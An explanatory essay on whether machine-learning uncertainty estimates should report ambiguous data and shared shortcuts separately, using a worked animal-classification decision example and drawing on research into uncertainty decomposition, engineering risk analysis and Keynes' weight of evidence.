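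## Should uncertainty estimates report ambiguous data and shortcuts separately?

Separate reporting is useful if the user can respond differently to each cause. If a picture is ambiguous, the user can abstain or give several possible answers. If the models have learned different cues, a new label can show which cue to trust. If they may share a shortcut, the user needs an outside check.

### A decision with stated costs

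Suppose a system has to name the animal in each picture. A wrong name loses 10 points, a right one loses none, and abstaining loses 3. The user can also give up 1 point for a new label before deciding.

For a silhouette at dusk, both ensemble members give each animal a probability of 0.5. Naming either animal has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so abstaining is better. A new label would only be another person's guess, so the user would still abstain after seeing it, and the total loss would be 4.

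For a cow on the beach, one member assigns probability 1 to "cow" because of the shape, and the other assigns probability 1 to "camel" because of the background. The average forecast is again 0.5, but anyone can see which animal it is, so a label that costs 1 resolves the uncertainty. If the label is wrong with probability e, buying and following it has an expected cost of 1 + 10e, which is less than the cost of abstaining as long as e is below 0.2.

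If both members rely on the background, they predict "camel" with probability 1 and the reported uncertainty is 0. Suppose the user has outside evidence of a 20% chance that the background is misleading. Acting on that prediction then has an expected cost of 2, so a label priced at 1 is worth buying.

| Picture | Reported total | Act now | Abstain | Buy a label, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
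| Ambiguous silhouette | 1 bit | 5 | **3** | 4 |
| Cow on the beach, different cues | 1 bit | 5 | 3 | **1** |
| Cow on the beach, shared cue | 0 bits | 2 | 3 | **1** |

When the ensemble's members rely on the same cue, the label is worth its price if the chance of error is above 10%, but we can't estimate that chance from the ensemble's outputs.

### How much is the distinction worth?

A user who sees only the total can't tell the silhouette from the disputed cow, but can still choose one policy for both. If a share a of these fifty-fifty pictures is ambiguous, always buying a label costs 1 + 3a on average, and always abstaining costs 3. With an accurate split into two components, the user can choose the best action for each picture and pays 1 + 2a. The split therefore saves the smaller of

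a and 2 − 2a

per picture. That is 0.5 if half the pictures are ambiguous, at most 0.67 (if two thirds are), and nothing if they are all of one kind.

The split also has to be accurate. Suppose half the pictures are ambiguous and the components indicate the wrong cause with probability e. The average cost is then 2 + 1.5e, so if e is above one third, the user would do better to ignore the components and always buy a label.

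Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied a related decision, in which a user rejects some inputs to limit both risk and regret. Risk is the expected loss on the accepted inputs, and regret is the part of that loss that the best possible predictor would have avoided. They prove that the best rule rejects an input when

(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty

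exceeds a threshold. The weight λ lies between 0.5, which ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and 1, which ranks them by epistemic uncertainty alone. Suppose one picture has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.6 and no epistemic uncertainty, while another has 0.1 and 0.4. The total is higher for the first picture, but the rule rejects the second one first if λ is above 0.56. Users with different limits therefore need different rankings, which no single number can provide.

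That proof uses the true components, but Paplhám and colleagues also tested fourteen estimation methods on images that several people had labelled. On most of the data sets, ranking the images by true risk gave a similar order to ranking them by true regret, so one accurate number would have been almost as good as two. On two data sets where the rankings clearly differed, accurate values for both components could have helped, but combining a method's two estimates typically brought it only 4% closer to the best possible result on one and 9% on the other than using its better estimate alone.

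### Do the components point to the right response?

Mukherjee and colleagues choose among four responses based on the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. If both are low, the system acts automatically. If only the epistemic estimate is high, its developers collect more data. If only the aleatoric estimate is high, a person reviews the case. If both are high, the system abstains. The scheme is weakest when the system acts automatically, because both estimates are also low when an ensemble's members share a shortcut.

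Their results also complicate the rule. In a test on film reviews, they corrected five of the attributes that the model infers from each text before it predicts the overall sentiment. Correcting the five with the highest aleatoric estimates raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, while correcting the five with the highest epistemic estimates raised it by 2.1. Human input may therefore be most valuable where the uncertainty is supposedly irreducible. The evidence is weak, though, because the film reviews had no record of annotator disagreement from which the model could learn what was ambiguous. A similar result on restaurant reviews is hard to interpret because that data set has only four attributes, and correcting the top five would correct all of them under either strategy.

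Heiss and colleagues suggest comparing the two components over a whole data set to decide whether to collect more labelled examples or measure more features of each one. But the comparison can be biased. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* proves that when a finite ensemble is confident enough, the aleatoric term always exceeds measured disagreement. For example, if four members give "cow" a probability of 0 and the fifth gives it 0.1, the aleatoric term is 0.094 bits and disagreement is 0.048 bits. Two thirds of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even though all of it comes from the one member that differs from the rest. Larger ensembles reduce this problem.

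Even the true epistemic uncertainty can be a poor guide to which examples to label. Paplhám and colleagues chose images to label by their true regret. This worked about as well as random choice or worse on a suite of image collections, but better than random choice on a collection of faces. Standard scores, such as the entropy of the forecast, generally worked better than true regret on both. The value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions for other images, and an image that the model gets badly wrong may resemble few others.

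### When one probability is enough

If the user can't get more information, abstaining is the better decision for both the silhouette and the disputed cow. In each case, acting has a loss of 5 and abstaining has a loss of 3, so the user needs only the average forecast.

In *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), a US panel on earthquake hazards gives the example of a coin toss. The uncertainty is aleatoric before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed but nobody has looked. A rational person would accept the same bets at both times.

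The panel adds an exception for decisions that later knowledge could change. Suppose a building needs a costly retrofit if its estimated earthquake hazard rises more than 20% above today's estimate. If research is equally likely to raise the estimate by half or cut it by half, the chance of a retrofit is 50%. If everyone expects the estimate to stay the same, the chance is zero. Today's average hazard is the same in both cases, but a cautious builder would choose a stronger design in the first.

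Repeated decisions are another exception. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) point out in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty can make events statistically dependent. Suppose a classifier has a 20% chance of error on each of 100 pictures. If the errors are independent, about 20 answers will be wrong, and rarely more than 30. If every answer depends on whether the same background rule holds, there is a 20% chance that all 100 are wrong. At a loss of 10 per error, the expected loss is 200 in both cases, but only the shared rule creates a serious risk of losing 1,000. Checking also takes much less work when the rule is shared, since a single label could reveal whether it holds for the whole set.

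### Categories that depend on the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) otherwise. They defend the distinction as practical because it shows which uncertainties might be worth reducing. Kirchhof and colleagues list this as a separate school of thought, in which practitioners use the two words only to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

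Two competent modellers can split the same uncertainty differently. The National Academies Press chapter compares a model in which earthquakes occur at random with one that describes individual faults whose number and position are uncertain. Both give about the same average hazard, but the second has much more epistemic uncertainty. A decision that depends on the amount of epistemic uncertainty therefore also depends on a largely arbitrary choice of model.

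Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2013), in *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, reached a similar conclusion about safety margins in ageing nuclear plants. The physical models they considered don't determine whether many of the inputs are aleatory or epistemic, and conclusions that support decisions are unlikely to hold if the inputs are reclassified. They call for a consistent and defensible basis for classifying inputs if analysts are to keep the distinction.

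Even uncertainty that is generally called aleatory comes partly from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies randomly, but engineers use historical records to estimate how much it varies, and longer records would improve the estimate.

The silhouette shows why this matters when choosing an action. Suppose a thermal camera could identify the animal at a loss of 2, which is less than the loss from abstaining. A rule of abstaining whenever aleatoric uncertainty is high would then be wrong, because the user has a better option even though the picture is just as ambiguous as before. Young's three-way classification removes part of the problem by specifying which data source could reduce the uncertainty. Specifying which features the model may use would still help.

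### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that two categories are too few for all the meanings researchers have given them. They have used "aleatoric" alone for four quantities that can all differ: the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the average entropy of the ensemble members' forecasts.

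The paper proposes to start from the available actions and their losses. Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss the user can achieve with their current beliefs. As in the work of Alamri and colleagues, the choice of loss determines the measure. The value of an observation is how much it is expected to lower that minimum expected loss.

In the animal example, the silhouette and the disputed cow both have an uncertainty of 3, because the user can always abstain. A label removes all of the cow's uncertainty and none of the silhouette's. After subtracting the label's price of 1, its net value is 2 for the cow and −1 for the silhouette. The calculation gives the right decision in both cases without classifying either uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic.

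This approach still needs more than the average forecast, because the user has to know how a label would change their beliefs. Forecasts for pairs of labels can show this, as in the method of Johnson and colleagues and in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). For the silhouette, all four combinations of "cow" and "camel" have a probability of 0.25. For the disputed cow, "cow, cow" and "camel, camel" each have a probability of 0.5, so the first label determines the second. Starting from the decision therefore replaces the two categories, but the report still needs more than one number.

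A badly named estimate can still be useful. In the experiments in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured disagreement was worse than total entropy at estimating how far uncertainty would fall in the long run, but better for choosing which examples to label. The paper suggests that disagreement is closer to how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise found that choosing examples to label, rejecting predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs benefit from different measures.

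This calculation also fails when the members share a shortcut, if the beliefs come only from the ensemble. Both members assign "camel" a probability of 1, so acting appears to have an expected loss of 0, and getting a label appears to add a loss of 1 for no benefit. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* accepts this limit and concludes that uncertainty alone doesn't show whether a model is trustworthy, and that users need some external source of truth.

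### Balance and weight of evidence

Philosophers distinguish the balance of evidence from its weight. The balance is how strongly the evidence favours one answer over another, and the weight is how much relevant evidence there is. The best-known discussion of weight is by the economist John Maynard Keynes.

Suppose 2 of 4 people have labelled a picture "cow", or 50 of 100 have. If every rate of "cow" labels was equally plausible at first, the forecast is 0.5 in both cases. One more "cow" label raises it to 0.57 in the first case but only to 0.505 in the second. The balance of evidence is the same, but the second forecast changes less because its evidence has more weight. Only the balance matters for a single bet, but weight matters when deciding whether to look for more evidence.

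Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence, not the total amount of information, which makes the idea useful for describing shortcuts. An ensemble trained on a million pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand can give a completely one-sided forecast for a cow on the beach, even though it has almost no relevant evidence. Balance and weight can therefore describe this case, which the two components miss.

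They don't provide a way to measure the weight of the evidence. The number of training pictures would greatly overstate it, and measured disagreement only shows whether the members' predictions conflict. Someone has to know whether the background matters to judge which pictures are relevant to a cow on the beach, and the ensemble has got that wrong.

### Three forms of reporting

An uncertainty report could contain one number, two components, or two components plus a record of outside tests. The table shows what each version would contain for the three pictures, using invented test results.

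| Form of report | Ambiguous silhouette | Cow on the beach, different cues | Cow on the beach, shared cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Aleatoric term and disagreement | 1 and 0 bits | 0 and 1 bit | 0 and 0 bits |
| Components and test record | 1 and 0 bits; people stay divided | 0 and 1 bit; one member follows the background | 0 and 0 bits; wrong on 10 of 50 labelled pictures with sand |

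One number is enough for a user who can only act or abstain on each picture. Reporting two components separately is better if the user can also buy labels and the components are reasonably accurate. If the ensemble members share a cue, neither form would lead anyone to check the picture of the cow on the beach.

Adding a third component called "shortcut uncertainty" would not solve the problem, because the outputs alone can't reveal a shared error. A value of 0 computed from them would suggest that a test had found no shortcuts when no test had been done, so "not tested" is a more accurate entry.

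The ambiguity component also needs its own evidence. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured how well different signals from a Llama model identified ambiguous questions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On AmbigQA, the six uncertainty scores reached only 0.54 or 0.55, while classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached 0.71 and 0.73. On TriviaQA, neither kind of signal scored above 0.57. When the data has repeated human labels, it is safer to report how those labels were divided.

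A test record can supply the probability missing from the decision example. If the ensemble was wrong on 10 of 50 randomly chosen pictures with sand, its estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. The whole interval is above 10%, the error rate at which a check becomes worthwhile, so the user should buy a label for each new picture with sand. The 50 test labels would cost 50, and each later check saves 1 on average, so the savings cover that cost after 50 more pictures. If the ensemble had instead made no errors on 29 randomly chosen pictures with sand, the upper 95% limit on its error rate would be just below 10%, and the user could reasonably stop checking.

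Kirchhof and colleagues propose that language models in conversation explain their uncertainty in words, including its cause, the possible answers and the information that would help. This works well for an ambiguous question, because the user can supply the missing detail. It works less well for a shared shortcut, because a model that is confidently wrong has no uncertainty to explain.

A record covers only the kinds of picture that someone thought to test, so a result for sand gives no assurance about snow or a new camera. To use the record, the user must also recognise that a new picture belongs to a tested kind. Retraining the models or changing the source of the pictures can make the results out of date. A useful record would therefore include the date, the model version, the number of pictures tested, how the testers chose them, and the cues that nobody has tested yet.
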